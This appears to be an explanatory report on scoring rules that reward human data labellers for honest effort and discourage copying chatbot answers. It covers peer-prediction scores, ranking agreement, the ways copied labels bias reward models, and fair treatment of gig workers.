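Yin and colleagues also warn that adding questions because the AI fails on them can distort the mix of questions. The requester can leave the added questions out of the final data, since she already knows their answers, but workers still see them. If the AI fails mostly on long legal arguments, for example, workers can learn to think hard about legal arguments and copy the AI's answers to everything else.

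## Scoring written feedback and rankings

The payment rules so far are for workers who choose from a few labels. AI developers also pay people to write critiques and to rank several answers. Correlated agreement is hard to use for these tasks because the requester has to know which pairs of reports occur together more often than chance. Two labels give her four pairs to count, while five answers can be ranked in 120 ways, which makes 14,400 pairs. Written critiques are also difficult because two people will almost never write the same one word for word.

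A language model can estimate how well one person's written feedback predicts another's. A ranking can be split into pairwise comparisons, which are easy to match.

### Predicting one review from another

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on the 2005 method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which pays a worker according to how well her report predicts a peer's. That method needs probabilities that requesters rarely have. A language model can supply them for text because it estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it.

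Their generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM) gives worker i the score

log Pr(rⱼ | rᵢ)

where rᵢ is her review, rⱼ is another worker's review of the same item, and the probability is the language model's estimate. If she points out a real gap in a paper's proof, the model will find it less surprising that the other reviewer does too. The requester can subtract log Pr(rⱼ), the figure without her review, so that the score becomes a gain in log-probability. This leaves her incentives unchanged, because nothing she writes affects the amount subtracted.

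A skim also earns something. A review that only mentions a new machine-learning algorithm makes words like "training" more likely in the other review. The second version, the generative synopsis peer prediction mechanism (GSPPM), therefore gives the language model a synopsis θ of the item, such as the paper's abstract:

log Pr(rⱼ | rᵢ, θ)

A review that repeats the abstract now adds almost nothing to the prediction. The abstract serves the same purpose here as the requester's model sample in conditioned correlated agreement.

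The proofs assume that the language model's predictions are nearly right. Let P be the true probability of each possible peer review, given the worker's own, and Q the model's estimate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the error in a forecast, must not exceed some small ε:

Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)) ≤ ε

Lu and colleagues also assume that a careful reader learns everything a skimmer would. Let Lᵢ be what worker i would learn from a skim. If the peer works honestly, careful work leads by at least these amounts on average, where I is the logarithmic version of mutual information:

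| Careful review compared with | GPPM | GSPPM |
|---|---|---|
| A skim | I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ given Lᵢ) − ε | I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ given θ and Lᵢ) − ε |
| No reading at all | I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ) − ε | I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ given θ) − ε |

If the abstract contains exactly what a skimmer would learn, the two GSPPM entries are equal. The guaranteed lead over a skimmer is the same as under GPPM, but skimming no longer earns more than not reading.

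However, ε may be large because errors add up over the length of a text. An average error of 0.05 per word in a 200-word review gives an ε of 10, which could easily exceed the information a careful review adds. The score might still work in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

The theorem also doesn't cover a worker who submits a chatbot's review, since a worker can't learn what a chatbot would write by reading carefully. It assumes that the peer is honest, so it doesn't cover groups of workers who all copy either. If everyone submits a review from the same chatbot, each review will predict the others very well.

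### Human reviews against GPT-4's

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020, when few reviewers could have used a language model. In each of 500 trials, they scored one human review against another of the same paper. They then replaced the first review with one that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote when given the paper. GPT-4 rewrote all the reviews in a standard form to remove differences in style, and Llama 2, an open model, estimated the probabilities.

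| Average fall in score | GPT-3.5 replaces the person | GPT-4 replaces the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPPM | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| GSPPM | 9.2 | 5.4 |

All four differences are larger than chance would explain, but individual scores vary widely. The drop in score for GPT-4 has a standard deviation of 20.5 under GPPM and 14.7 under GSPPM. If the differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly do, the human review beats GPT-4's about 56% of the time under GPPM and 64% under GSPPM. A person would have to write about 135 reviews under GPPM, or 20 under GSPPM, to have a 95% chance of outscoring GPT-4 in total.

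GPPM also passed some simpler tests on these reviews and on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Average scores fell when the researchers deleted every other sentence of a review or replaced it with a review of something else.

The other reviewer was human in all these trials, so the experiment tests only a single copier. Using the abstract would probably not stop several copiers, because GPT-4 was given the whole paper and two of its reviews are likely to share remarks that go beyond the abstract.

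The language models date from 2023. GPT-4's reviews scored closer to people's than GPT-3.5's did, and a current model's reviews might score higher than people's. A current model would probably also be better at predicting reviews, which could help the requester. The 2023 results don't show which effect would be larger.

Lu and colleagues offer another way to calculate the score when the language model doesn't reveal its probabilities. GPT-4 splits the peer's review into separate judgements and rates how strongly the worker's review supports or contradicts each one, from 3 to −3. The worker's score is the sum of these ratings. She loses nothing for points that the peer didn't make, so she could ask a chatbot for every criticism it can generate and submit them all. Lu and colleagues leave the problem of sophisticated manipulation to future work.

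### Removing what the model would have written

A more direct way to deal with copying is to compare reviews after removing whatever a language model would have written. Zhang and colleagues outline how to do this as an extension of their conditioned score:

1. A language model turns each review into a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each aspect of the paper, such as its writing or novelty. Negative numbers mean criticism. Call the list φ(X).
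2. The requester has a language model write its own review and turns that into a list, φ(Z).
3. She treats the lists as arrows in space, and removes from each worker's arrow the part that points along φ(Z): φ′(X) = φ(X) − (φ(X) · u)u, where u is φ(Z) scaled to length 1.
4. She scores two workers by the cosine of the angle between their remaining arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

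Suppose reviews are scored on writing, novelty and data, and the model's review praises all three, giving (1, 1, 1). Two people both like the writing and think the idea is old, but only the second likes the data, so their reviews are (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 1). After subtracting each review's component along the model's review, the cosine between the two is 0.87.

The method can fail badly when workers copy, because the cosine ignores the arrows' length. Suppose two workers use the same chatbot, and its answer, (1, 1, 0.5), is slightly less positive about the data than the requester's sample was. The subtraction leaves only small remainders, but they are identical, so the copiers score a perfect 1. Multiplying the remainders without rescaling them would give the two people 2 and the copiers 0.17, but it would also encourage workers to exaggerate.

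The proofs for the conditioned score don't apply to this extension because they require independent questions drawn from the same source, and the aspects of one paper don't meet that requirement. Zhang and colleagues call the extension a preliminary step and leave large-scale testing to later work.

If the requester has a trusted written answer, she can compare each worker's text with that instead, as *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) does. As with any spot check, a worker who copies a chatbot will still score well if the chatbot's answer is close to the trusted one.

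### Squeezing a judgement into two labels

If the requester asks only for a verdict, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", there is no text to score. But a worker's impression of a message is more detailed than either label can express, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this can undermine honest reporting even if everyone does the work.

Each worker's impression is modelled as a number. In the main example, this number is the sum of a quality that all workers perceive and an error personal to each worker, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The requester announces a cut-off, and workers are supposed to report "high" when their impression is above it.

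Suppose the cut-off for "toxic" is such that workers flag 5% of messages, and one worker sees a message exactly on the line. Her impression is unusually high, probably in part because of her own error, so she should expect a peer to find the message milder. The chance that the peer flags it is only 17%. What she does next depends on the payment rule:

- Under output agreement, "not toxic" will match 83% of the time, so she writes that. Other workers do the same with borderline messages, which raises the cut-off in practice. It keeps rising until nobody flags anything.
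- Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, "toxic" has an expected score of 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12, and "not toxic" has 0.83 − 0.95 = −0.12. She flags the message, as do others in her position, and the cut-off falls until workers flag half of all messages.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a worker's judgement is one of the two labels. The drift is a mathematical prediction about workers who gradually adjust to one another, and Frongillo and colleagues didn't test it on people. With other distributions of impressions, several cut-offs can be stable, but the requester doesn't control the distribution.

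Their remedy is to collect finer grades and merge them afterwards. In the same example, if workers use four grades and neighbouring grades count as agreement, the cut-offs settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The requester can then define "toxic" as the top grade, the top two or the top three, which covers about 30%, 50% or 70% of messages. This gives her some choice, but none of these shares is close to the 5% she wanted.

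Frongillo and colleagues say workers could coordinate on something irrelevant, such as the first word of an essay, and think this is probably impossible to rule out completely. They don't analyse copying.

Comparing two answers largely avoids the drifting cut-off. If the answers appear in random order, the natural cut-off is the point where they seem equally good, and each position wins half the time. In the example, the cut-off also settles there under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. A scale that distinguishes "slightly better" from "clearly better" has more cut-offs, and those could still drift.

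### Paying for agreement between rankings

A ranking consists entirely of such comparisons. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay workers according to how many of them match:

score = pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order

The Kendall tau distance, d, is the number of pairs that two workers rank in opposite order. For M answers, the score is M(M − 1)/2 − 2d. If one worker ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and score 5 − 1 = 4.

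Honesty is safe under this score if three conditions hold:

- Before reading the answers, a worker has no reason to expect any one of them to be better than another.
- The answers' names or positions don't affect how people judge them.
- Take any set of impressions that puts two answers in their true order. Swapping the impressions of those two answers must make the set less likely.

Several standard models of ranking meet these conditions, including the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. The third condition can fail if workers occasionally make very large errors.

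Under these conditions, a worker should think an honest peer is more likely to agree than disagree with each of her comparisons. This holds whatever else she knows, including how much better one answer is and why, so she loses nothing by reducing a detailed opinion to a ranking. Output agreement failed for rare labels, but that problem doesn't arise here because neither order of a pair is rarer than the other.

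Chen and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If a worker's peers are honest, an honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other ranking would. This matters if her pay depends on passing a threshold, or if she dislikes risk. The proof starts from a dishonest ranking and repeatedly swaps neighbouring answers that are in the wrong order by her own judgement, until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes only one comparison and can't lower her chance of reaching any score.

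The guarantee extends to workers who pick only their top few answers. It also covers workers who each rank a different subset of the answers, provided that another worker might rank the same pairs and that the requester scores each worker against one randomly chosen peer.

### Copied rankings

If all workers rank the answers in the order they appear, they agree perfectly without reading anything. The requester can prevent this by shuffling the answers separately for each worker. Chen and colleagues prove that, if workers then have only their own judgements to rely on, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and the only other one that pays as much is for everyone to reverse their rankings.

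Shuffling the answers doesn't stop workers from copying a chatbot's ranking, because the chatbot reads the answers and can rank them regardless of the order they appear in. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions exclude signals of this kind, giving the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of by quality.

If workers rank four answers and each of the six pairs behaves like a question in the running example, every average score is 12 times what it was under correlated agreement. Two copiers therefore still score about two and a half times as much as two honest workers.

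As with spot checks, a labeller ranking answers by preference can do better by copying a chatbot than by working, even if nobody else copies, as long as the chatbot can guess what most people like. The first condition excludes this, since it assumes that nobody knows beforehand which answers are popular.

Chen and colleagues tested the score on simulated workers and on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. In the simulations, honest rankings had the advantage at every threshold. In the sushi data, people's own rankings mostly scored better than random, partly shuffled, fixed or reversed ones, though not at every threshold. The experiments didn't include a ranking copied from a language model.

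A requester could combine rankings with conditioned correlated agreement. After the workers submit their rankings, she would draw one pair at random from each set of answers and group the pairs by which answer her own language model prefers. Using only one pair from each set keeps the comparisons independent, as the conditioned score requires. The average scores would be the same as for single comparisons. She could still train on all six comparisons in each ranking, but each worker's pay would depend on only one of them, so luck would affect pay more. Chen and colleagues' guarantee about thresholds would no longer apply.

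## When a copied label does harm

In the running example, a copied label is right 74% of the time and an honest one 80%. A difference of six percentage points may not seem worth the effort of discouraging copying, and on some tasks a language model may judge better than the worker.

But the requester can get the model's label without the worker. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. What matters, then, is how much a worker's label adds. Suppose the requester takes the majority of two workers' labels and one sample of her own:

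| Labels combined | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers and one sample | 87.7% | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Two copiers and one sample | 74.9% | 94.1% | 75.0% |

The honest workers improve on the sample alone by 13.7 points, but the copiers improve on it by only 0.9, which two more samples would have matched for under two cents. Worse, three matching labels from copiers look like consensus but are wrong a quarter of the time, whereas matching labels from honest workers would almost always be right (last two columns).

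Honest labels would still be worth buying if the model were as accurate as the workers. If all three were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time with honest workers and about 81% with copiers.

The advantage disappears when the model is much better than the workers. Once it is right more than about 94% of the time, it is more likely to be right than two honest workers who both disagree with it. Honest labels can still help the requester find the model's mistakes, which copied labels would almost never do. If the model is right 95% of the time, both workers will disagree with it on 7% of questions, and those contain 64% of its mistakes. An expert who rechecked only those questions could raise accuracy to 98.2%.

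### What the label is for

A label's accuracy matters only if there is a correct answer. Coyne distinguishes between roles, and whether a model's label could replace a person's depends on the role.

When workers apply the designers' judgement to new examples, for instance about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, a model can replace them if it predicts the designers' choices as well as the workers do. The designers can test this against their own labels and overrule any label they dislike. Developers already do something similar in Constitutional AI, where people write the principles and a language model applies them. Copying still wastes the requester's money, and she may miss some useful questions. The InstructGPT researchers answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer has no reason to ask any.

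A model can also provide evidence about facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct, but the requester should count its evidence only once. The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. In the running example, a majority of 11 honest workers is right 98.8% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority of 11 copiers, and adding more copiers doesn't help.

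A requester who wants to know what a community finds offensive, or which answers people prefer, needs to know how opinion is divided. Copied labels can make a mild preference look strong, even though no single one looks wrong. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer 1, and a chatbot always picks the more popular answer. If 30% of the workers copy the chatbot and the rest give their own views, 72% of the labels will favour answer 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores rises from 0.41 to 0.94.

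Much of the disagreement in preference data seems to be real. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined comparisons that people disagreed on, taken from Anthropic's published data. It traced 28% of the disagreement to subjectivity, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. A model could replace people only if it could estimate how their answers would split, and the requester would need real people's answers to check that estimate.

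The last role Coyne describes is authority, as when representatives of the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. On this view, choices carry weight because of who makes them, so a model can't replace those people even if it predicts every choice correctly, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them, so people still make the decision. But if members of the group secretly copied from the developer's own chatbot, the developer would be training on the chatbot's answers and presenting them as the public's views. Coyne warns that a developer can appear to hand over responsibility in this way while keeping most of the control.

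### Human and AI feedback compared

Early evidence in favour of model labels came from simple classification. Liu cites a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT classified text better than Mechanical Turk workers. Liu also cites a report from the labelling company Toloka, in which GPT-4 correctly identified whether a review was positive or negative 93% of the time, compared with 95.3% for trained workers. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are more useful for showing how much the choice of workers matters than for judging whether models or workers would do better today.

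Lambert notes that the early findings in favour of using AI feedback to compare chatbot answers came especially from tests limited to chat. In later work with broader tests that included reasoning, the best results came from sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Miranda and colleagues, who introduced the MultiPref data, studied this kind of routing in 2024.

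Routing the harder questions to people makes copying more harmful, because the model is least reliable on those questions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the easier half of questions and 58% of the harder half, or 74% overall. If the requester sends the harder half to careful workers who are right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 85%. If the workers copy the model, accuracy stays at 74%, and she has paid human prices for the model's labels on half the questions.

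Some developers also use human labels to guide a much larger number of AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) began with comparisons that people had checked under a strict protocol. They used these to find where their reward model went wrong, then had language models label similar comparisons, with the human-checked ones as examples. The process produced 26 million training pairs, and their best reward model beat every other open one on seven benchmarks. Experiments that varied parts of the process supported the use of human labels. A copied label among the human-checked ones could conceal a mistake in the reward model and also give the language models a bad example to follow.

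A statistical correction for AI bias has the same weakness. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start with many AI labels and a smaller set of comparisons that people have labelled. They get AI labels for the smaller set too, so that they can measure how far the two kinds differ:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled set − average of [loss with the AI label − loss with the human label]

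The loss measures how badly the model being trained fits the labels, and the average covers the human-labelled comparisons. Weights adjust for the possibility that different models wrote the answers in the two sets. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the correction improved results and brought them close to those from clean labels throughout, although some tests used a model in place of people.

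If the "human" labels are copies, the two losses inside the brackets are the same on average and the correction vanishes. Suppose the AI picks the longer answer 15 percentage points more often than people do. If 40% of the human labels are copies, the requester will measure a bias of only 9 points. She will remove those 9 points, leave 6 in the data, and believe she has dealt with the problem. Xia and colleagues also point out that mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set doesn't generally remove the bias.

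### What a reward model learns from copies

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has the reverse. A developer can average out noise, but not bias, by buying more labels.

In the running example, if some workers guess and the rest are honest, most labels on a typical question still favour the right answer. Copying does more harm on the quarter of questions where the model's opinion is wrong, because copiers answer only 2% of them correctly. Once more than about 38% of the workers copy, most labels on those questions favour the wrong answer, however many labels the requester buys. If the wrong answers have something in common, such as being long, a reward model can learn to favour that feature on other questions too.

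Existing reward models already seem to share some of language models' biases. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested whether they could pick the story that people preferred from a pair. They did significantly worse when a person had written the preferred story and a language model had written the other than when language models had written both. One suggested reason is that language models favour machine-written text.

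*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models scored answers from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also scored Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

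Neither study trained a reward model on labels that workers had secretly copied, so we can only infer the effect of copying from the effect of AI labels. That inference is fairly safe, since a copied label is an AI label, but the size of the effect would depend on how many workers copied and which models they copied from.

### If the model is the better judge

Conditioned correlated agreement pays workers for agreement that the requester's model sample doesn't explain. This makes sense if the agreement comes from knowledge the model lacks, but people can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, notes that every annotator may be wrong about the same item because of common biases in human reasoning.

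Suppose the model is always right, and 20% of the questions contain a persuasive wrong answer. Careful workers are right on 40% of those questions and 90% of the others, so they are right 80% of the time overall. Two of them would earn a conditioned score of 0.08, entirely because the same questions fool them both. An expert who was never fooled would always agree with the model and score zero, like a copier. The requester would also be paying for worse labels, because a majority vote of two workers and the model would be right 92% of the time, while the model alone would always be right.

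Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and intend their method mainly for questions where human judgement is the standard.

That limit is reasonable, but a requester may not know which side of it she is on. She could find out by getting an expert's answers to some questions on which two workers agree with each other and disagree with the model. The workers are right on 85% of these questions in the running example and on none of them in the example with persuasive wrong answers. A few dozen answers would be enough to tell the two situations apart, provided the expert isn't fooled by the same things as the workers. If the model is right, the requester should stop buying this kind of label or use people only to look for the model's mistakes.

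The objection is weaker for preferences. If people agree that they like an answer and the model doesn't predict this, that is what the requester is paying to learn. They might change their minds on reflection, say after noticing that the answer only flattered them, so the developer has to decide, separately from the scoring rule, whether it wants people's immediate reactions or their considered views.

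### Using a model and then thinking

Many workers may use a language model without letting it make the judgement for them. The Skywork protocol lets annotators use search engines and language models, and requires a search when they check facts. Annotators may not rely fully on a model, and they remain responsible for the final choice. Researchers are also fairly tolerant of help with written answers. Of 120 who gave Velutharambath and colleagues an opinion, 61 described acceptable uses, such as polishing grammar or checking facts, and 14 said no use was acceptable.

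However, assistance that improves each worker's label can make the combined result worse. Suppose a worker in the running example is right 95% of the time on the half of the questions she is sure about, and 65% of the time on the rest. If she submits the language model's answer whenever she is unsure, her accuracy rises from 80% to 84.5%. But if two workers do this, the majority vote of their labels and the requester's sample is right only 80.9% of the time, compared with 87.7% if they had relied on themselves, because the same model's answer now often counts two or three times.

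The requester would do better to first ask workers for their own answers and whether they are sure. With that information from both workers and her own sample, she could be right 90.8% of the time. After answering, workers could consult a chatbot and record any change of mind separately. Workers could still copy their first answer, so the requester also needs a payment rule that discourages this.

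A spot check that pays for correct labels rewards this worker for using the model. But her conditioned score with an honest partner falls from 0.139 to 0.109, because her labels add less to what the requester already had. Zhang and colleagues leave separating harmful cheating from productive collaboration to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a requester who uses the conditioned score should tell workers that outside help can lower their pay, even when it improves their answers.

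A worker whose honest opinion matches the model's has a stronger complaint. She did the work, and her agreement is useful evidence that the model's answers reflect the views of people like her. Treating it as a sign of copying also distorts the data. Suppose 30% of the population agrees with the model and the requester wrongly removes half of them. Their share of the remaining workers falls to about 18%, which defeats the purpose of recruiting a representative group.

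### Strict rules and fair treatment

The requester has good reasons to be strict. She can't see what happened on the worker's phone, and every permitted use of a language model gives a copier an excuse. Bad labels also harm the people who eventually use the chatbot, who have no say in the matter. Workers who label honestly lose out too if copiers can underbid them or finish more tasks.

A requester who acts on weak evidence will punish honest people, as the mistaken bans at Scale AI and the low scores of some honest raters show. She can protect the data without punishing anyone by leaving out suspect labels but still paying for them. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing a study's results with and without suspect answers, which would show whether those answers change the findings.

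Disclosure would help even more. Once the requester knows that a label is a copy, she can drop it and buy another. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest asking workers which tool they used, for what, and how heavily they relied on it. Workers will answer truthfully only if admitting to copying leaves them no worse off than saying nothing. A requester could let them mark a label as assisted, pay them the base rate for it without the bonus, and dismiss only those who repeatedly conceal copying.

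People accused of copying also need a way to contest it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared AI answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over three days. The worker had earned roughly $20 to $30 when Outlier suspended the account for an alleged policy breach. Outlier never paid the worker or properly answered questions about the suspension. The article gives one side of the story and doesn't specify the breach, but workers can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is. An appeal could include a short supervised session on new questions, to give the requester some labels that are certainly the worker's own.

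Pay directly affects copying. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by technology workers in the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. More than half of those with an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The sample may lean towards people with grievances, but a time limit that is too short gives even a conscientious worker a reason to copy.

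At $15 an hour, a comparison that takes five minutes to judge carefully costs $1.25 of the worker's time, about 42 times the 3 cents in the running example. To deter a lone copier, the bonus under the conditioned score would have to rise in proportion, from 24 cents a point to nearly $10, and honest workers would earn about $1.37 a label. If the requester instead allows three minutes and pays a flat 75 cents, a careful worker earns $9 an hour and someone who copies in one minute earns $45.
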